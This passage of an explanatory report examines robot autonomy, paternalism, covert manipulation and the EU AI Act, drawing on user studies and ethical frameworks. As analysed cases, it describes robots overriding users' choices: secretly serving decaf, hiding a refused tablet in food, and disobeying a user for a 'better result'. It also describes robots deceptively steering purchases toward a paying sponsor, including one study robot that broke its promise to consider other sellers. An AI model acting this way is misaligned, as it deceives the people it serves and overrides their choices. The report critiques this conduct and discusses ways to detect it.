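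Softer wording may not prevent this. *The Impact of Conversational Delivery Styles on Perceived Autonomy during Collaborative Ideation* describes an experiment in which 20 pairs of people brainstormed with a Pepper robot that spoke either assertively or supportively. The supportive robot left people slightly more frustrated about their autonomy than the assertive one did (2.43 against 2.03). The evidence is weak, because the result was borderline (p = 0.050) and the analysis seems to have treated the two members of each pair as independent, but it is a reason to test supportive wording before relying on it.

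### Control over what?

Whether people want a robot to decide for them depends a good deal on the decision. Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2019), in *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality*, studied this at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, an ordinary home fitted out for experiments. Fifty people did each of four tasks twice with a robot called Sunflower, once with the robot making the decisions and once making them themselves.

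| Task | Preferred to decide themselves | Preferred the robot to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a doctor's appointment | 84% | 12% |
| Building a Lego figure | 78% | 20% |
| Dancing | 48% | 26% |
| Carrying biscuits to the living room | 18% | 78% |

The researchers had expected people to want more control over more critical tasks, meaning those where safety, correctness and attention to detail matter most. But people gave the appointment and the biscuits the same median rating for criticality, 4 out of 5, and preferred to decide for themselves only with the appointment. When the robot picked the appointment, some said they felt "infantilised". It took the first free slot in their diary, which didn't show whether they wanted to keep that time free. With the biscuits, deciding for themselves meant steering the robot with voice commands such as "left" and "stop", which was tedious, and the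 robot sometimes seemed to ignore them. They preferred to let it drive itself, even though they felt less in control.

An earlier Hertfordshire experiment supports the same conclusion. A companion robot either started a cleaning robot itself or sent the person to do it, and people preferred the companion to start the cleaner without waiting for their approval. Chanseau and colleagues report that people with a more controlling nature were more likely to want this autonomy. This may be because someone who likes to be in charge cares about having a clean floor on time, and approving every start is one more chore.

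But the finding is shaky. In the 2019 study, a questionnaire on how much control people like to have in life didn't predict which version of any task they preferred. The paper also uses the same earlier experiment to derive the opposite hypothesis, that more controlling people want less autonomy.

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, found that people did want more control as the risk rose. They surveyed 21 people, mostly young women, about four imaginary versions of a household robot. For watering plants or fetching the post, most preferred a robot that worked on its own. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching prescribed medicine, they preferred to control it themselves and ranked the fully autonomous robot last. The participants didn't operate a robot in the survey, though, and some might have changed their minds after steering one around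 a kitchen, as people in the biscuit study apparently did.

The survey's more useful result is that people's sense of agency (feeling in control of one's actions and their results) was higher with an autonomous robot that had learned from their own demonstrations than with a fully autonomous one. On a five-point scale, the researchers' model predicted scores of 2.5 and 1.5 for these robots, and 3.4 for a robot that people controlled directly. If this holds outside a survey, a robot that visibly learns from a person's corrections could take more initiative without making her feel that she has lost control of her kitchen.

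A robot can make people feel in control by reading them well. *Control Without Control* (2026) reports on two assistive robots that responded to people's natural behaviour instead of commands. In 11 of 15 relevant responses about a feeding robot, and 13 of 15 about the other, people described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to their actions and state of mind. They felt less in control when the feeding robot brought a bite too early, or when they felt they had to sit unnaturally still so that it wouldn't misread them. A few preferred a simpler version that waited for them to open their mouths, because they knew exactly how to make it move.

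Woźniak and colleagues studied how people responded when a robot disobeyed them to get them a better result. Ratings of the robot's cooperativeness fell into two clusters, a disagreement that an average can hide. They also found no relation between how much people trusted the robot and how much control they felt they had. The museum visitors rated the changed tour higher but the robot's behaviour lower. A designer who asks for only one of these ratings could easily conclude that everyone is satisfied.

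### What older adults expect a robot to notice

Many older adults want a robot to notice when to leave them alone. In the recordings that Tewari and Lindgren showed, the robot kept asking about someone's pain while the person was trying to watch television. One older viewer said that a robot meant to reduce pain shouldn't keep reminding people of it. Another thought the robot should learn to wait when it gets a short answer. Some viewers found it polite that the robot apologised before interrupting, but others felt it shouldn't have interrupted at all.

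Seven of the 20 viewers, two of them older adults, commented that the robot didn't understand the person's mood. Seven, also including two older adults, thought it had missed what the person was trying to do. Five older adults wanted it to behave with more empathy and less formality, while the younger viewers paid more attention to its gaze and slow replies. The viewers were judging somebody else's conversation, and might be more or less patient with a robot in their own home.

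Older people's expectations of robots are hard to satisfy together. *User Needs and Preferences for Multimodal Interaction in Social Robots* cites research in which older people hoped that robots would understand them and remember their preferences, but worried about excessive control and loss of privacy. They may also not tell a robot what it needs to know. In *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, a nursing assistant predicts that residents in a low mood wouldn't want to confide in a robot. If that is right, the robot will have to guess how residents feel when they are least likely to correct it.

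### How preferences change over weeks

How much people want to delegate to a robot can change a lot in the first few weeks. In Hata and colleagues' museum study, when someone blocked the way, participants could speak up themselves or press a button to have the robot ask the person to move. The table shows the share of these exchanges that each participant left to the robot.

| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
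|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| P2 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| P3 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| P4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

(The paper describes these as shares of all alerts, but P4 acted on only 33% of her alerts in the first week, so they must leave out the times when nobody spoke.)

The average rose from 48% in the first week to 77% in the second and then stayed level. Participants also agreed more strongly over time that it was better for the robot to ask. Several said the robot's voice carried better in a noisy room. P4, who was shy about approaching strangers, was glad from the start to let the robot do it.

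A robot could draw the wrong conclusion from P1's choices. He valued doing things for himself and never used the button in the first week. In the second week, the museum was so noisy that people often couldn't hear him, and he let the robot speak more than half the time. If the robot had recorded that he now liked it to speak for him, that record would have been wrong a week later. It should have stored the noise along with his choice. Early behaviour can also mislead a robot. P2 pressed the buttons in her first session mainly to find out what they did.

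Six people and three sessions are too few to show where such preferences settle, and the crowds varied from week to week. The robot also spoke for people only when they pressed the button, so the study didn't test whether people who grow happier to hand over a job would also get used to a robot that takes it over without being asked.

Harari and Amir suggest that an assistant should start by only making suggestions and let people opt into more initiative as they get to know it. They recommend separate settings for different tasks and an easy way to undo what the assistant does. The coffee drinker would also need a simple way to reduce the assistant's initiative again, since P1 wanted less help in his third week than in his second.

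## Paternalism, manipulation and whose interests the robot serves

A robot's designer has to decide whether it may step in without a person's agreement when she is about to hurt herself, even if she has told it to take less initiative. *Paternalism* means interfering with a person's choice, for her own good, without her consent. A robot that hides the biscuits because it infers that she eats too many is being paternalistic, but not if she asked it to hide them.

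Interference is easier to defend when it corrects a mistake about means than when it overrides a choice of ends. A woman who takes the wrong road to the chemist has made a mistake about means, but if she decides to go to the pub instead, she has chosen a different end. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the man should normally get a warning and then decide whether to cross.

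### A hidden hazard, a cup of decaf and a refused tablet

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn this idea into a test. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants the uptown train but is so absorbed in the conversation that he boards the downtown one, and his friend drags him off. They consider this justified because:

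1. the friend knows what he would choose if he were informed and thinking clearly;
2. he is missing a fact that would change his choice;
3. there is no time to tell him;
4. dragging him off costs him no more than the mistake would.

If the friend had injured him, or stopped the whole train, the last condition would fail. The table applies the test to three cases. In one, a guide robot is walking with a blind woman towards an open cellar hatch. In another, a robot serves decaf as coffee to the novelist who writes at night. In the third, a man refuses his blood-pressure tablet because it makes him dizzy, and his robot could crush the tablet into his soup.

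| Condition | Open hatch | Decaf served as coffee | Refused tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot knows what the person would choose | Yes, she doesn't want to fall | Doubtful, she may prefer to write | No, he has said he doesn't want it |
| The person is missing a decisive fact | Yes, the hatch is open | Only if she doesn't know how coffee affects her sleep | Only if he misunderstands what the tablet is for |
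| There is no time to explain | Yes, if she is one step away | No | No |
| Interfering costs no more than the mistake | Yes, if the robot stops her gently | Doubtful, she may lose an evening's work | Unclear, it depends how much he needs the tablet |

The robot may stop the woman at the edge of the hatch. But if the hatch is fifty metres away, the robot has time to tell her about it, and she may have her own reasons for staying on that street. If she only asked to reach the chemist and left the route to the robot, taking another street is not paternalistic.

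Serving the novelist decaf without telling her fails the test even if she knows nothing about caffeine, because the robot can speak to her before it pours. If she does know about caffeine and still wants coffee, the robot is overriding her choice of ends.

The refused tablet is harder because more is at stake and the refusal could still rest on a mistake. The robot can ask him why. If he has confused it with an antibiotic he finished last week, the robot can correct him, and he may well take the tablet. If he is afraid that dizziness will make him fall, he has weighed one danger against another, and the robot can offer to call his doctor, who might change the drug. If the robot hid the tablet in his soup, it would treat his decision as an oversight. In most countries, a competent adult may refuse treatment even when doctors think the refusal unwise.

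A man with advanced dementia may be unable to make this decision. For such cases, London and Heidari describe the *substituted judgment* standard, under which a proxy tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, given the goals and values he has expressed. Critics object that proxies often can't tell what someone would want in a specific situation. A robot that met him after he became ill is probably even less able to tell, so it should report the refusal to whoever has the legal authority to decide.

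### Defer, inform or protect

A robot that always deferred to the person's choice would let the blind woman step into the hatch, which she never chose to do. There are still reasons to defer. The person has to live with the result, and she knows things about her life that the robot doesn't. London and Heidari warn that helpers are likely to be badly calibrated about other people's values, so mistaken interference would be common. Even when the robot is right, she may care about making the decision herself.

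Another answer is to act on what the person would want if she were informed. This explains why the robot may stop the woman at the hatch, and it means the robot judges her choice by her own standards. But designers can easily attribute their own preferences to the informed person. A designer who cares more about sleep than novels will tend to imagine that an informed novelist would agree. That is another reason for the robot to tell the actual novelist what it knows and accept her decision.

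A third answer is that the robot has some responsibility for her wellbeing, whatever she prefers. Gabriel's point that people's preferences adapt to bad conditions supports this answer. The best other argument for it is that some choices destroy the ability to make later ones. For example, a woman who stops eating will soon be too weak to pursue any of her plans. The obvious objection is that a robot with this responsibility could interfere with almost everything she does.

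London and Heidari limit that responsibility by protecting what she is able to do, instead of making her do it. They build on Sen's theory of capabilities and Martha Nussbaum's version of it. A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as reading or being well rested. Her functionings depend on her resources *x*, her personal characteristics *c*, the society she lives in *s*, and how she uses what she has, *f*:

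b = f(x; s, c)

Here b lists her functionings. All the lists she could achieve make up her freedom, Q. Her *real freedom*, Q*, contains only those that keep her above a minimum level of basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over her surroundings. An interaction with an AI system is permissible only if:

- it leaves her at least one way of living above that minimum, so Q* is not empty;
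- for each of the best lives open to her, it leaves her an option that is at least as good by her own considered values.

These conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. Considered values differ from passing preferences, such as a sudden craving. The model also keeps a person's values separate, whereas the expected-value table for the coffee added them into one total. Suppose the novelist cares about her book and her health. An evening of coffee and writing scores 8 for the book and 3 for health, while decaf and an early night score 4 and 7. Both evenings total 11, but each is better on one value, so both are among her best options. If the robot secretly switches her to decaf, it breaks the second condition, because it takes away the first evening and leaves her no option that scores 8 for the book.

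Suppose instead that the robot cooks dinner, so that she can drink her coffee and write at five. If that evening scores 8 and 6, it is better for her health than the late night and no worse for the book, and she can still choose the early night. London and Heidari call this *meaningful benefit*. They contrast it with trivial benefits, such as when a smart speaker saves someone from picking up a phone to play music.

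The model doesn't settle every hard case. London and Heidari suggest that society can reasonably prohibit very dangerous activities, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, but say that a ban for the climbers' own good has to meet the conditions for justified paternalism. An experienced climber who knows the danger isn't acting out of ignorance, so it is hard to see how the ban could meet them. London and Heidari also don't intend the model to be programmed into a machine, and expect that trying to do so would raise serious ethical and technical problems. A designer can use it to think about a robot's effects, but shouldn't expect the robot to calculate a user's real freedom.

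### Castelfranchi's defence of tutelage

Castelfranchi objects to calling every form of care for another person's interests paternalism, a habit he blames on liberal ideology. He reserves the word for a manipulative and selfish imitation of tutelage. On this view, a daughter who takes over her father's bills because he keeps forgetting them is acting as a tutor, but she is being paternalistic if she does it to get control of his money.

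London and Heidari would describe the selfish daughter differently. They keep *paternalism* for people trying to do good, and use *exploitation* for those who steer someone for material gain. *Domination* is their broader term for making someone serve another's goals, whatever her own values are. The disagreement is partly about words, but Castelfranchi's definition gives the helper's motive more weight. That is a problem for judging robots, because a well-meaning designer and a greedy one could both program the robot to serve decaf as coffee, and the novelist would lose the same choice in both cases.

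Castelfranchi doesn't rely on good motives alone, and argues that open recommendations, arguments and even obligations are better than hidden influence. He therefore criticises *nudges*, which steer people by changing how options appear without forbidding any of them. He would presumably prefer a robot that tells the novelist to drink decaf over one that quietly moves the decaf to the front of the cupboard.

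His ranking is less convincing for obligations. If the robot locks the coffee away and tells the novelist, she knows what it has done and can argue with it, but she can't have coffee. The nudge influences her without her knowledge but leaves the coffee within reach. Openness and freedom to choose are both worth protecting, and a recommendation protects both.

### Approval before and after

Castelfranchi also asks whether a person's later consent or satisfaction makes an intervention less manipulative. That depends partly on what caused the satisfaction. When the man on the platform thanks his friend, he confirms a wish he had before his friend touched him. But the novelist may approve of decaf after a month only because she has got used to it.

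Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the switch did or didn't fit the values she started with. If it did, there is a 90% chance that she will approve later. If it didn't, the chance depends on how easily people change their minds. If they rarely do, it might be 20%, and her approval would raise the probability that the switch fit her original values from 50% to 82%. If people get used to almost anything, it might be 70%, and her approval would raise that probability only to 56%.

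She gives better evidence if she learns about the switch, goes back to regular coffee for a week and then chooses decaf. But some interventions improve people's judgement, and their original values may then be the wrong standard. A child who practises the piano under protest may be grateful at twenty because she now understands music. London and Heidari leave such cases aside by treating a person's values as fixed. They also judge an interaction by the options it leaves a person before she chooses, so her later satisfaction can't by itself make it permissible.

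Consent in advance avoids much of this difficulty. London and Heidari give the example of software that stops people sending messages when they are drunk, which it detects by setting them simple maths problems. Someone could also install a system that cuts off scam calls, or blocks gift-card purchases after a suspicious message. These restrictions are acceptable because the person sets them up herself, to prevent behaviour she can foresee, and limits how long and how far they apply.

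The novelist may still change her mind. Suppose she tells the robot at breakfast to refuse her coffee after eight in the evening, then orders a cup at nine. If the robot always follows her latest order, the breakfast instruction has no effect. But if it always refuses, she can't adapt to a deadline that her editor moved that afternoon. They could agree that the robot will wait ten minutes and then make the coffee if she still wants it, which gives a craving time to pass but still lets her have coffee when she needs it for the deadline.

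### When the robot also works for someone else

A robot can understand a person well and still use that knowledge to serve someone else's interests. The museum robot takes into account how important the curators think each work is, and visitors may expect that. A household robot that earns commission on groceries has a stronger incentive to steer its user's choices, and she may not know about the commission.

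Suppose it infers that the novelist is tired and facing a deadline. It could use this to suggest a nap, or to offer her expensive coffee when she is least likely to compare prices. The inference is the same in both cases, and only the planner's aim has changed. Say she values ordinary coffee at 8 and a premium brand at 7, while the seller values the two sales at 1 and 6. The robot scores each coffee by this formula, where *w* is the weight it gives the seller:

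score = (1 − w) × value to her + w × value to the seller

The robot chooses the premium brand whenever *w* is above 1/6. The novelist still gets a coffee she likes almost as much, so she has little reason to complain. A more accurate user model makes this steering easier, because the robot can better predict how far it can move from her first choice before she objects.

The novelist can't detect this from a single cup, but she might from a pattern. Honest mistakes should favour the sponsor about as often as they go against it. If the robot chose at random between two equally suitable products 20 times, it would pick the sponsor's at least 17 times in only about one of every 800 such series. A household seldom makes that many comparable purchases, so a consumer organisation could run the test more easily, using invented customers. The novelist could ask the robot to leave out the sponsor's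 products and see whether it finds something better, or give another company's assistant the same information. It would also help if the robot told her who pays it and showed the seller's influence separately from its estimate of what suits her.

Sellers may not welcome a robot that works only for the buyer. *Artificial social intelligence* (Conte, 1999) cites BargainFinder, an early shopping program that several CD shops banned, possibly because its aims did not benefit any particular shop. A company that wants its robot to deal with many shops may therefore feel pressure to consider the shops' interests too.

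### Do people notice?

In *The robotic mentalist*, Finkel and Krämer (2022) tested whether people become wary of a mind-reading robot when it works for a company. They expected the ability to normally make a robot more credible, but thought people would see it as a threat if the company might use it to manipulate them. The 200 participants were mostly students at a German university.

Participants first read about a Pepper robot and answered questions on three picture stories. In one story, someone moves a muffin while its owner isn't looking. Depending on their group, participants learned that the robot couldn't reason about minds at all, that it had its own aims but couldn't understand other people's beliefs, or that it knew the owner would look in the wrong place. Pepper then asked each person five questions about a friend and recommended three gift vouchers. Half the participants heard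 that a voucher company supported the robot, and the other half heard that a student project did. In the company version, Pepper promised to consider other sellers too, then recommended only the company's vouchers.

Neither the robot's ability to understand minds nor the company's involvement had a clear overall effect on how credible people found the robot or how willing they were to buy. Among those who thought the robot understood other people's beliefs, willingness to buy averaged 5.33 out of 7 in the company version and 5.54 in the student version. Trustworthiness averaged 4.90 and 4.98, respectively. People saw the robot as more empathetic when it seemed better at understanding minds. In both versions, most participants thought the robot itself had chosen the vouchers (84% overall).

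This is some reason to worry that users will overlook the company behind a robot, but the experiment was a weak test of it. Participants were only slightly more suspicious of the company than of the students, rating the supporter's manipulative intent at 4.82 and 4.32 respectively. Only 146 of the 200 remembered which kind of organisation the supporter was. They met the robot in a university laboratory and had nothing real to buy. They read about its mind-reading ability but never saw it at work, since a person in the next room controlled the robot and everyone got the same three recommendations. Someone who has lived with a robot for a year and seen how well it predicts her might react more strongly to learning that it earns commission.

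### Consent to being read

A robot that looks for unstated needs has to watch people even when they aren't asking for anything, because evidence such as a skipped meal or an open laptop can turn up at any hour. Conte recognised early on that assistants which go beyond a user's requests need private, even intimate, information about the user, and argued that the user should be able to understand what the assistants know and how they use it.

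But Conte also thought that control was only a partial solution, since an assistant that consults its user at every step isn't much use. To earn trust, it should also take care not to harm the user's other goals, and ask the user when it can't settle a conflict between their goals and interests.

Consent is difficult because people can't easily foresee what a robot will infer. A woman might let it read her shopping list so that it can reorder milk, without realising that the list could also reveal a pregnancy. So she should be able to give separate permission for collecting information, drawing particular kinds of conclusion and acting on them. She might let the robot record when she goes to bed and draw conclusions about her sleep, but forbid it to draw conclusions about her mood or to change her drinks because of what it infers. The robot could ask again before drawing a new kind of conclusion.

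The client's permission doesn't cover everyone else in the room. The robot may also record her husband, her friends and a paid carer. The carer can hardly object without risking her job, and a log of the client's day also shows when the carer arrived and how often she sat down. The robot could reduce the harm by processing video on the device, deleting it quickly and building no profiles of visitors. It could also let anyone pause the recording, although it might then miss a fall.

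A robot may monitor someone who never agreed to it. In an example from London and Heidari, someone buys a monitoring system to keep an older relative safe, but the relative cares more about her privacy. The system then serves the buyer's idea of the relative's interests instead of her own. If the buyer hides how much the system records, this is also deception. If the relative accepts the system only because the buyer would otherwise stop helping her, it is coercion.

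### European law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act regulates both emotion recognition and manipulation, but some of its rules don't apply yet.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, on exploiting vulnerability, and on inferring emotions at work or in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition is in use | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, including emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban | 2 December 2027 |
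| High-risk requirements for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also exempts systems whose type and model are already on the market when the requirements start, unless the design changes significantly. A company could therefore launch an emotion-reading companion robot in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements. The regulation also moved the safety requirements for AI in machines to machinery law, which may apply to robots too.

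The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as someone's face or voice. This includes hearing anger in the novelist's voice, but not inferring a deadline from her open laptop. The Act doesn't count tiredness or pain as emotions. The ban covers workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A client's home is also a carer's workplace, so a robot that reads the carer's mood there may well break the ban, even if the law allows it to read the client's.

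Where emotion recognition is legal, an organisation that uses it must tell people by the time they are first exposed to it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Visitors to a care home should therefore be told when they arrive. Another firm, Stephenson Harwood, says that giving notice doesn't by itself make the use lawful. The organisation must also provide the information that data protection law requires, as William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* points out. But the Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely private purposes from its disclosure duties, so someone visiting a friend at home may get no warning.

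The EU AI Act's manipulation ban covers AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only when the system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour even if the designers didn't intend them to. A separate ban covers AI that distorts people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely.

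A robot that serves decaf as regular coffee probably breaks neither ban, because a cup of decaf rarely causes significant harm. That could change if the robot knew the novelist was about to drive through the night and relied on coffee to stay awake. A companion robot that used an old man's loneliness to sell him a subscription he couldn't afford might break both.

Fines for breaking the bans can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. But about a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced enforcement. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, though a practice outside the bans can still break data protection or consumer law. A user who discovers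 that her robot has been favouring a sponsor may have a better case under those laws than under the AI Act, since she may not have to show that the coffee significantly harmed her.
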